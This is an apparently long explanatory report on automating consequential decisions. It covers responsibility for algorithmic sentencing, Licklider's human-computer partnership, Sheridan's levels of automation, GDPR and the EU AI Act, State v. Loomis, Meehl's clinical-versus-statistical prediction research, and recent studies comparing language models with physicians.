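Recognition matters even when the sentence is right. A human judge is also answerable for the sentence, which matters most when she gets it wrong. The defendant can ask her to explain herself, and other people can criticise her. Weizenbaum had written in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that nobody therefore has a basis for challenging it.

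The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how responsibility gets lost among the people around a computer. She called one barrier to holding anyone responsible the problem of many hands. If the sentencing program treats an old conviction as a recent one, the fault might lie with the programmers, the officials who bought the program or the clerk who entered the date. Each of them can blame the others or the computer.

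Requiring a judge to sign every sentence might not solve this. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warned that people who supervise automated systems can become "moral crumple zones". They absorb the blame when a system they only partly control fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. A judge who signs 80 sentences a day is formally answerable for them but may have no real chance to notice a mistake.

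The best reply is that the person who answers for a decision need not be the one who makes it. The ministry that adopts the program could accept responsibility for every sentence, publish the rules the program follows, and let defendants appeal to human judges. In many countries people can't sue a judge over a sentence. She answers for it mainly by giving reasons and letting a higher court correct her, and the program could meet both requirements. The program might be easier to hold to account, because auditors could run it on ten thousand old cases and measure exactly how much it adds to a sentence for a previous conviction, whereas a judge's habit of being harsh towards one kind of defendant is hard to prove.

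Nissenbaum's own proposals fit this reply. She wanted people to assume that somebody is responsible for a failure unless a careful inquiry shows otherwise, and she favoured making the producers of important software pay for harm caused by defects even when nobody can prove negligence. But holding somebody responsible doesn't guarantee a quick remedy. Australia's government was answerable for the false Robodebt debts throughout, and people still waited years for a settlement and a royal commission. A man serving 18 months needs someone to correct a mistake within weeks. That is demanding, but a court could do it without having judges pass every sentence.

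### What sentencing is for

If a person who owes an apology has a program write and send it, and never reads it himself, he hasn't apologised, even if the wording is fine. Some people think of punishment in a similar way. They think that sentencing an offender is a way for his community to tell him it condemns what he did, and that a program can't condemn anyone because it doesn't belong to the community and has no attitude towards the crime.

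Susienka makes a different argument about practices, based on how handing over the work affects the people who hand it over. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who wrote that in a free society every statement about what the law requires also raises the question of "whether it should be followed". A judge applying a law to the person in front of her may come to think the law is wrong. Susienka argues that if a program does this work, fewer people will confront what their laws do, and citizens will gradually stop feeling responsible for them. She takes this idea of responsibility from John Dewey, who thought that democracy depends on people helping to form the values they live by.

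A case from Utah illustrates her point. In 2004 Judge Paul Cassell sentenced Weldon Angelos, a first-time offender in his twenties, to 55 years in prison for selling marijuana while carrying a gun. Federal law required him to add long minimum terms together. In his ruling, Cassell called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational" and urged the president to shorten it and Congress to change the law. Angelos left prison in 2016, and two years later Congress stopped requiring such long additional terms for most offenders in his position. A program that applied the law correctly would have produced the same sentence, but without any objection unless somebody had designed it to raise one.

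The case only partly supports Susienka. Cassell still imposed the sentence, and Angelos spent more than a decade in prison. Many other people campaigned against these laws, so it is hard to say how much the judge's protest contributed. But the case suggests that a person with almost no freedom to decide a sentence can still do something useful in a courtroom that has little to do with choosing the right length.

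Defenders of the program can reply that the answer depends on what sentencing is for. If the aim is to deter burglars and keep dangerous ones away from the public, the program works as well as a judge, and the comparison with an apology fails. If the aim is condemnation, a legislature could still express it in the law, a jury in its verdict, and a judge in a few words to the offender, while the program set only the number of months. It would also be hard to justify giving one burglar twice as long a sentence as another just to keep judges thinking about punishment.

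This reply is strong against the claim that a machine can't take part in condemning anyone, but weaker against Susienka's worry that people will stop noticing what their laws do. A legislature that never sees the offenders is unlikely to notice on its own. The court could have judges read every twentieth case, meet the offender and publish their criticisms. With 2,000 burglars a year, judges would hold 100 meetings. That would be enough to show that a law was regularly too harsh, but not necessarily that it was cruel to a few people. A judge who only reviewed a sentence also might not protest as strongly as Cassell did when he had to impose one himself.

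## The view that machines should advise and people should decide

A court with a good sentencing program could let it propose 18 months and leave the judge free to impose a different sentence. Many engineers, economists and legislators favour an arrangement like this, in which a machine does the work leading up to a decision and a person decides. They give two reasons for leaving the decision to a person. One is that people are better at making it, which could stop being true. The other is that the decision belongs to people even if a machine would decide better.

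### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960), a psychologist who had studied his own working day, made an influential early proposal in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would take.

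Licklider therefore proposed a partnership. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data and plot the graphs. People would also handle events that the program had no routine for. He pointed out that although each such event is very unlikely, the chance that at least one will happen is too high to neglect. If a system faces 100 independent kinds of mishap, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day, the chance of at least one that day is nearly 10 per cent.

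Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had meant to automate completely. The operators of those systems did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, and they were there "more to help than to be helped". Both arrangements might look like a person and a computer working together, but the person directs the work only in Licklider's partnership.

The roles of person and machine always overlapped. Licklider expected the computer to make elementary evaluations of possible actions wherever there were enough statistics, and he noted that the American air defence system SAGE already suggested courses of action. He thought that if a person and a computer both recalled relevant precedents and arrived at the same plan, it would be hard to separate their contributions.

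Licklider didn't expect this division of work to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His case for the partnership depends on what each partner does better, so it gives no reason to keep a person in charge of evaluation once a machine evaluates better.

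### Dividing a decision into parts

Gorry and Morton applied the division within a single decision, giving the computer whichever of Simon's three phases people understood well enough to write down. When a problem is hard to spot but easy to solve, they suggested that the manager and the computer search for it together and that the computer then devise and choose the solution by itself. So their framework doesn't always leave the final choice to a person.

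They also sorted decisions by their purpose, using three categories from Robert Anthony, who studied planning in companies. These are some of their examples:

| | Carrying out specific tasks | Managing people and resources | Setting the firm's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured | Reordering stock | Short-term forecasting | Choosing a mix of tankers and pipelines |
| Unstructured | Scheduling jobs on machines | Preparing a budget | Buying another company |

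Gorry and Morton thought a simulation could largely settle an oil company's choice between tankers and pipelines, whereas no good automatic method existed for scheduling a day's work in a machine shop. The oil company's choice involves far more money, so a rule that computers should make small decisions and people should make large ones would have assigned both decisions wrongly.

The framework also tends to reduce the share of decisions left to the manager. To support an unstructured decision, designers first have to model how the manager makes it, and Gorry and Morton recognised that this work speeds up the transfer of decisions to the computer. Something similar can happen today when a firm records how its staff correct a language model's drafts, because the firm can use those corrections to train a model that needs less correcting.

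Jarvis quotes a 1978 book by Peter Keen and Michael Scott Morton, the Morton of the framework, which described unstructured decisions as ones that people can't structure or that "have not yet been examined in depth". A decision that can't be structured could stay with a manager indefinitely, but one that hasn't been examined would stay with her only until an analyst had time to study it. Nobody can easily tell which kind a decision is until someone has tried to structure it.

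### Cheap prediction and the value of outcomes

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divided the work differently in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They described recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, by which they meant using information one has to produce information one lacks. A diagnosis is a prediction in this sense, even though the patient already has the disease. They used "judgement" more narrowly than this report usually does, to mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth. When something becomes cheaper, people usually want more of the things they use with it, so the economists expected cheaper prediction to make human judgement more valuable.

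A medical example shows how this could happen. Two women are considering a drug that prevents strokes but will make them tired for years. One thinks a stroke would be 10 times as bad as the tiredness, and the other thinks it would be 30 times as bad. If p is the chance of a stroke without the drug and V is how many times worse the stroke would be, taking the drug makes sense when:

p × V > 1

Their doctor knows only that the average risk is 2 per cent. This gives 0.2 for the first woman and 0.6 for the second, so both should refuse the drug, and neither needs to think carefully about how bad a stroke would be. Then a program predicts that each has a 5 per cent risk. The figures become 0.5 and 1.5, so the first woman should still refuse but the second should take it. With the better prediction, the right choice depends on how bad each woman thinks a stroke would be.

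An even better prediction could have the opposite effect. If the program could predict with certainty who would have a stroke, each woman would take the drug only if she was going to have one. Both would still have to think a stroke worse than tiredness, but the difference between 10 and 30 would no longer matter. Judgement in the economists' sense therefore seems most valuable when predictions distinguish between people but leave considerable doubt, as most medical predictions do.

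Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also recognised that a machine might learn to predict people's judgements if it had enough examples. A program trained on thousands of patients' choices might predict correctly that the second woman would take the drug. Even a good guess at her values wouldn't give the program the right to choose for her. If 90 per cent of similar patients take the drug and she refuses, the doctor should accept her refusal. The patient's right to choose supports the economists' division better than the claim that machines can't work out what people want.

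### Letting the formula decide

Some psychologists would reverse these roles. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, argued that clinicians supply information that tables of past cases can't replace, but that a fixed rule should combine this information and make the final decision. They built on a neglected part of Meehl's book on clinical and statistical prediction. In a bank that worked this way, a loan officer would interview the applicant, rate from 1 to 5 how convincing his explanation for the missed payment was, and enter the rating into a formula that would approve or refuse the loan. The officer could not overrule the result.

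Dana and Thomas reported two studies. In the first, prediction models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against models fitted to data by statistical regression. In the second, people's overall predictions were less accurate than those a rule made by combining their smaller judgements. The clinicians' knowledge was useful in both studies, but the second suggests that people lose some of it when they combine their judgements in their heads.

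In *Expert measurement and mechanical combination* (1972), Hillel Einhorn studied pathologists who looked at biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but formulas that combined the feature ratings did, to some extent. The pathologists had seen something relevant in the tissue but could not turn it into a useful overall judgement.

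These studies count against the assumption that people are best at the last step. They don't show that a formula can run unsupervised, since it can only use the ratings somebody thought to ask for. If an applicant mentions that his shop burned down yesterday, the loan officer needs some way to stop the process. But if she can stop it whenever she has a strong feeling about an applicant, she is again relying on her own intuition to decide.

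Dana and Thomas saw no ethical reason to resist explicit rules for socially important decisions. Their studies measured accuracy, so they can't support that view on their own. A defendant who wants a person to be responsible for his sentence may object even to an accurate formula.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers needed a more detailed vocabulary than "advising" and "deciding". Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that people controlled from a distance. Controlling every movement of a mechanical arm through murky water is slow, so it helps if a computer can do part of the work, such as unscrewing a nut once the operator has shown it where the nut is. Their scale of ten levels describes how much a computer might take over. In the form that later engineers usually quote, it runs roughly as follows:

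| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
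| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A bank's program that prints "refuse" for a loan officer to consider is at level 4. If it sends the refusal letter itself, it is at level 7 or higher, depending on what it reports to the staff.

The American Patriot missile system can operate at two neighbouring levels of automation. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that an operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode (level 5). In automatic mode (level 6), the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. The same officer may sit at the same screen in both modes, but doing nothing permits a launch only in automatic mode.

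Crews usually left the Patriot in automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Patriot radar was known to show false targets when other batteries were nearby. Cummings and colleagues considered 15 seconds too short for operators to rule out a false target or check whether an aircraft was friendly. The operators had the authority to stop a launch but often lacked the time and information to use it well.

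The scale doesn't account for the person's workload. In a Tomahawk missile simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators performed significantly worse when supervising 16 missiles than when supervising 8 or 12. An employer can therefore make the person's job harder by adding cases, without changing the level of automation.

A later refinement, which Sheridan helped to develop, assigns separate levels of automation to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This describes many systems better than a single number does. For example, a hospital program might collect test results and estimate risks automatically but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

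Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, made the more basic objection that a single scale implies people must lose control whenever a machine does more. He quoted Sheridan's own remark from 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman wanted designers to treat automation and human control as separate dimensions and aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot can achieve both by letting a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. The makers of the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, installed an automatic system that the user manual didn't mention, and pilots received no training in how to override it. Shneiderman accepted that some devices, such as airbags, must act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

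His two dimensions work well for tools that people steer continuously. A surgeon, for example, can see where an instrument is going and correct it. The dimensions fit a criminal sentence or a loan refusal less well, because at some point someone's choice has to be final. A program could give a judge excellent summaries of earlier cases without reducing her control at all, but if it also imposed the sentence, she would lose control that a better display couldn't restore.

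### What the law asks of the person

Lawmakers have written several versions of this division into law, each requiring something different of the person involved. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's highest court extended this to some credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

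The right has exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision completely if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person "obtain human intervention", express a point of view and contest the decision. A bank that meets these conditions can therefore refuse a loan automatically, as long as the applicant can have a member of staff review the refusal afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of circumstances in which full automation is allowed. The proposal would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision.

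The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with looser rules that allow most significant automated decisions, but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them give their views and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Clicking "approve" without reading the file should not count as meaningful involvement, but regulators and courts will have to work out much of what does.

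The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the person's ability to supervise. It classes as high-risk those systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. One of its recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The binding provisions are less direct. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

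These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses in areas such as courts, credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

American courts considered the question in the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned that a commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk to the community, then sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its scoring method secret.

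In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use them "to determine whether an offender is incarcerated" or to set the severity of a sentence. A score may help a judge consider whether someone can live safely under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor. The judge must also explain other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed", and the report containing the score must warn about the score's weaknesses.

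This requires more than letting a judge overrule a program, since she must have reasons that would support the sentence without it. The requirement is still hard to enforce. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but nobody could rerun the hearing without the score to check. If a high score makes a judge more severe, she can still cite the offender's past convictions as her independent reasons, and may sincerely believe that they were enough.

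Employment law is moving in the same direction. In September 2026 California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they relied on one "primarily", a human reviewer would have had to examine its output and gather any other relevant information. The review requirement matters because without it a ban on AI-only decisions might change very little. A manager who receives only the program's recommendation can sign the dismissal, but she can't find out from it that the worker missed his targets because he was in hospital.

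### Goals and means in an AI laboratory

OpenAI uses a division much like Licklider's in its own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities".

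The system also needs help carrying out the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the word "still" in its description of who sets the priorities allows for change, much as Licklider's "at least in the early years" did.

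Even a permanent commitment would leave the system some influence over the ends. Licklider found that he chose which questions to tackle partly by whether he could manage the clerical work. Researchers may likewise favour projects that their system does quickly, and its results will affect what they think is worth trying next. If the system also writes the list of possible projects, people can have full authority to choose from it and never learn about a better project it left out. People would need to keep developing some ideas of their own, and occasionally fund a project that the system does badly.

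## Who judges better when the outcome can be checked

Researchers have compared experts with formulas for about a century, mostly on questions whose answers can later be checked, such as whether someone violates parole or whether a patient has a blood clot. In Moor's terms, these questions have clear standards. Formulas have usually done at least as well as the experts, but the size of their advantage depends partly on which mistakes the researchers counted. In some settings, including bail, the decision itself can prevent anyone from observing the outcome, which makes it harder to check who was right.

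### Burgess's parole scores

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would keep to the conditions of their release. He took 21 facts from each man's file, such as his age, offence and work record, and scored each fact 1 if parolees who shared it had violated parole less often than average, and 0 if not. At Joliet prison, for example, 28.4 per cent of all parolees violated parole, but only 12.2 per cent of those with a regular work record did, so a man with a regular work record scored 1. A man who had never worked scored 0 for work, because 44.4 per cent of such men violated parole.

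Burgess then added up the points. With some of the score groups merged, the results for 1,000 Joliet men, which Karl Schuessler reprinted in an article on parole prediction, were as follows:

| Points | Men | Violated parole | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1% |
| 13–15 | 231 | 11 | 5% |
| 10–12 | 304 | 71 | 23% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 44% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76% |

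Only one of the 68 men with the highest scores violated parole, and his violation was minor. Of the 25 with the lowest scores, 19 violated, 16 of them seriously.

Prison psychiatrists had also predicted how the men would do. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025) gives results for two of them. When Burgess predicted success for everyone with at least ten points, he was right about 86 per cent of the men he expected to succeed and 51 per cent of those he expected to violate. One psychiatrist's figures were 85 and 30 per cent, and the other's were 80 and 51. The psychiatrists also left some men unclassified, while Burgess used the points to make a prediction for everyone.

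*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a larger study of three psychiatrists and 3,000 men from three prisons. In their account, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the points system at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. In all the accounts, the psychiatrists skipped some of the men, probably those who were harder to judge.

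Burgess's system was only slightly more accurate than predicting that every man would succeed. With the cut-off at ten points, it was correct for roughly 722 of the 1,000 Joliet men, while the blanket prediction would have been correct for 715. The points were useful mainly because they separated men with very low risks from men with very high ones, so a board could choose the level of risk at which it would act. Burgess had also used these same men's outcomes to decide which facts earned points, which must have made his system look a little better than it was. With so many men and only one point for each fact, the effect was probably small.

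### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl generalized such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by asking whether a fixed formula or an expert makes more accurate predictions from the same facts about a person. He restricted the question to problems with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a student will pass or fail, and judged both methods by their average success over many cases. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

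He also separated combining information from collecting it, so a formula could use a clinician's observations. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study that did this, using a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electric shock treatment. Some items were loose judgements, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Among patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90 per cent and the psychiatrists for 52 per cent. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Grove and Meehl suspected that the psychiatrists' forecasts had influenced the staff who later rated the outcomes, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

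In some of the early studies, the experts had much more information than the formula. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude test and high school marks. The counsellors had both of these, plus other tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were worse at predicting men's.

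Many psychologists doubted that such averages could apply to an individual. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He argued that the delinquent will either reoffend or not, and that someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. Allport was right about that, but no clinician knows all the causes. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, answering the same complaint in medicine, pointed out that if every patient really were unique, a doctor couldn't learn anything from earlier patients either.

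### Two reviews of the evidence

Grove and Meehl reported a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's for the same people. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies. The formula did clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians did clearly better in 8. "Clearly better" meant a difference roughly as large as being right 60 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

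The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of these studies and never had less. Their experience and years of training made almost no difference to how well they did against the formula. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some kind of prediction at which clinicians excelled, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Those studies did not, for example, involve an unusual number of doctors.

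In the full analysis, published in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. So formulas rarely do worse than experts, but they don't usually beat them by much. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count a tie in favour of the formula because formulas generally cost less. Lower cost is a sensible reason for a hospital to use a formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate.

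Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners and found 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the strictest set, which contained 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate. Recht reports that 52 per cent of the comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent were about even, and 10 per cent favoured the clinician. This supports the earlier review, but less than an entirely new set of studies would, because both reviews cover decades of the same mental health research.

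### When doctors hold their own

A later review of medical diagnosis had quite different results. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule had assessed the same real patients for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and throat infections. For each of the 46 comparisons in these studies, the reviewers examined how many patients the doctors and the rule each judged to be free of the condition, and how many of those patients actually had it.

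The rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 of the 46 comparisons. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in both of those it also raised more false alarms. But in nine comparisons the rule improved on the doctors by raising fewer false alarms while missing about as many cases. Sanders and colleagues concluded that rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment".

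One of their studies, from 1991, shows why it can be hard to name a winner. Doctors and a rule judged which of 257 hospital patients had bacteria in their blood, and a blood culture gave the answer. The percentages in the review correspond to about these numbers:

| | Doctors | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected patients missed, out of 36 | 17 | 1 |
| Uninfected patients flagged, out of 221 | 35 | 88 |

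The rule found 16 more infections but raised 53 more false alarms. That makes it the better method if missing an infection is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and most doctors would probably say it is. But the doctors might also have found the extra infections if told to flag any patient with even a modest risk. Sanders and colleagues thought different thresholds probably explained most of the differences they saw between rules and doctors.

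The two bodies of research also used different methods. Sanders and colleagues accepted only rules that researchers had tested on patients from a different time, place or setting than the patients used to develop them. Rules usually lose some accuracy in this kind of test. Grove and Meehl list no such requirement among their selection criteria. In 33 of the 46 medical comparisons, the doctors had also filled in a form covering the facts used in the rule, which may have helped them look for the right things.

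Medicine itself is a less convincing explanation, since Grove and Meehl's review included medical diagnoses and found no special advantage for doctors there. Nobody can say how much each difference between the reviews contributed, because no study varied them one at a time. The reviewers also rated 27 of the 31 medical studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

The ankle studies show how much the conditions of a test can affect its result. In two of three studies, a well-known set of rules for deciding who needs an X-ray flagged more patients than the doctors did. But the doctors probably knew that all the patients would have an X-ray anyway, or that they could order one at any time, so saying "no fracture" carried little risk. Emergency doctors were more cautious in a randomised trial where their decisions had consequences. They sent 99.6 per cent of patients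 for an X-ray, while doctors who applied the rules sent 79 per cent.

### Why averages favour a formula

Recht thinks formulas win Meehl's contest almost by definition. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, 30 will violate parole, and a forecaster gets one mark for each correct prediction.

| Method | Successes predicted correctly | Violations predicted correctly | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
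| Predict success for all 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Pick 20 violators from the record alone | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Pick the 20 who seem evasive in an interview | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Use a formula that includes evasiveness | 65 | 15 | 80 |

A psychiatrist who sees only the record cannot tell these men apart. If he picks 20 as likely violators, on average only 6 of them will violate, and he scores fewer marks than someone who gave all 100 the same answer. He can raise his score to 80 by interviewing the men, if the 20 who seem evasive include 15 who go on to violate, but then he is using information the formula lacks. Once someone records which men were evasive, the formula can predict violation for them and success for the rest, and also score 80.

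The argument works for any way of scoring. Let q be the share of a group for whom the event happens, and p the prediction. S(p, 1) is the score for that prediction if the event happens and S(p, 0) the score if it doesn't. The group's average score is then:

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

This expression depends on the prisoners only through the rate q, so the same prediction is best for everyone in the group. The overall score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size, so a forecaster who makes the best prediction for each group gets the best possible overall score.

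Forecasters can also give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A common method, the Brier score, penalises them by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. For a whole group the average penalty comes to:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero when p equals q. For the 100 prisoners, a forecast of 30 per cent for each man gives a penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 50 per cent gives 0.25. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the way predictions are scored determines the best way to make them. In his view, people who agree to score by averages have agreed to a contest that a statistical rule should win.

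In practice, nobody knows q until afterwards. A formula estimates it from past cases and does well only while new cases resemble the old ones. Recht points out that hospitals may leave a risk score unchanged for decades even though it stops working well within years.

The derivation also explains less of the evidence than Recht suggests. It proves that nobody using the same record can beat the best possible formula, but the psychiatrist could have equalled it by predicting success for all 100 men. The proof doesn't explain why experts so often fell short, which reflects people's tendency to give different answers to similar cases. It also doesn't apply to most of the studies that Grove and Meehl counted, because the clinicians had extra information. Those clinicians could have beaten the formulas but seldom did. The rules that Sanders and colleagues reviewed were ordinary ones applied to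 new patients, and the proof doesn't guarantee that such rules will beat a good doctor.

### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl knew that experts sometimes notice a relevant fact that no formula includes. In his best-known example, a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home, while the chance of his going calculated from the table is still 90 per cent.

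The clinician is obviously right about the leg. Meehl replied that people should still count how often she is right when she departs from the table. Suppose she makes predictions for 1,000 professors like Glotz. The table would predict that all of them will go to the cinema, and it would be right for 900 of them. Ten have broken legs, and she correctly predicts that they will stay at home. But she also predicts, on a feeling, that 40 others will stay at home, and only 4 of them do. The broken legs gain her 10 correct predictions and the feelings lose her a net 32, so she is right for 878 professors.

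An override improves a yes-or-no prediction only if it is right more than half the time. Overrides based on a fact like a broken leg easily meet that standard and those based on a vague feeling usually don't, but in real work the two are harder to tell apart. A loan officer who thinks an applicant "didn't seem honest" may have noticed something important or may simply dislike him. She might need to make a hundred overrides before she could tell from her record which was usually the case, and if her reason was very unusual, she would never make that many.

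Meehl took this to mean that the actuary, the person who keeps the count, always has the final word. Recht disagrees, arguing that the person affected by a decision cares more about her own case than about the average, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out.

The point about benefits seems stronger than the one about averages. A patient who will have only one operation has good reason to prefer the method that is right more often, since she can't know beforehand whether she will be an exception. But if the score counts only deaths, it leaves out whether she can walk afterwards. The method with the better average score might then be worse for her and for most other patients.

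### Language models against physicians

Meehl's formulas could use only facts that somebody had turned into numbers or categories. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed patient records, which makes much more of what a doctor knows available to a machine. However, a language model isn't a formula fitted to past patients with known outcomes, so Recht's proof doesn't show whether it will beat a doctor, and researchers have to test it.

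*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The system started with a few lines about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price. Another language model, which had the full case, supplied the answers. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, the system reached the right diagnosis in about 80 per cent of cases. Twenty-one experienced doctors from the United States and Britain, who worked on some of the same cases, were right about 20 per cent of the time and spent more on tests.

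The gap is large enough to matter, but the test conditions put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and the researchers didn't let them consult books, colleagues or the internet. A language model scored each answer by comparing it with the published diagnosis. Every patient had a serious or unusual disease, so the study could not show how often the system would order unnecessary tests for someone with a cold. Microsoft, which sells AI products to hospitals, designed and paid for the study.

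In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues compared Google's system AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Trained actors played patients from 159 scripted cases and consulted either AMIE or one of the doctors by text chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated its performance higher on 30 of 32 measures. Because actors can answer unexpected questions, the test was closer to a consultation than a published case is. But few doctors diagnose strangers by text chat, and the test involved no physical examinations. Google's parent company funded the work.

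In a 2025 extension of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested a model from OpenAI's o1 series on the records of fewer than 80 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two senior doctors listed possible diagnoses using the text in each record at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. Other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. At arrival, when the records contained the least information, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of the patients, and the two doctors did so for about half. The gap was smaller by admission.

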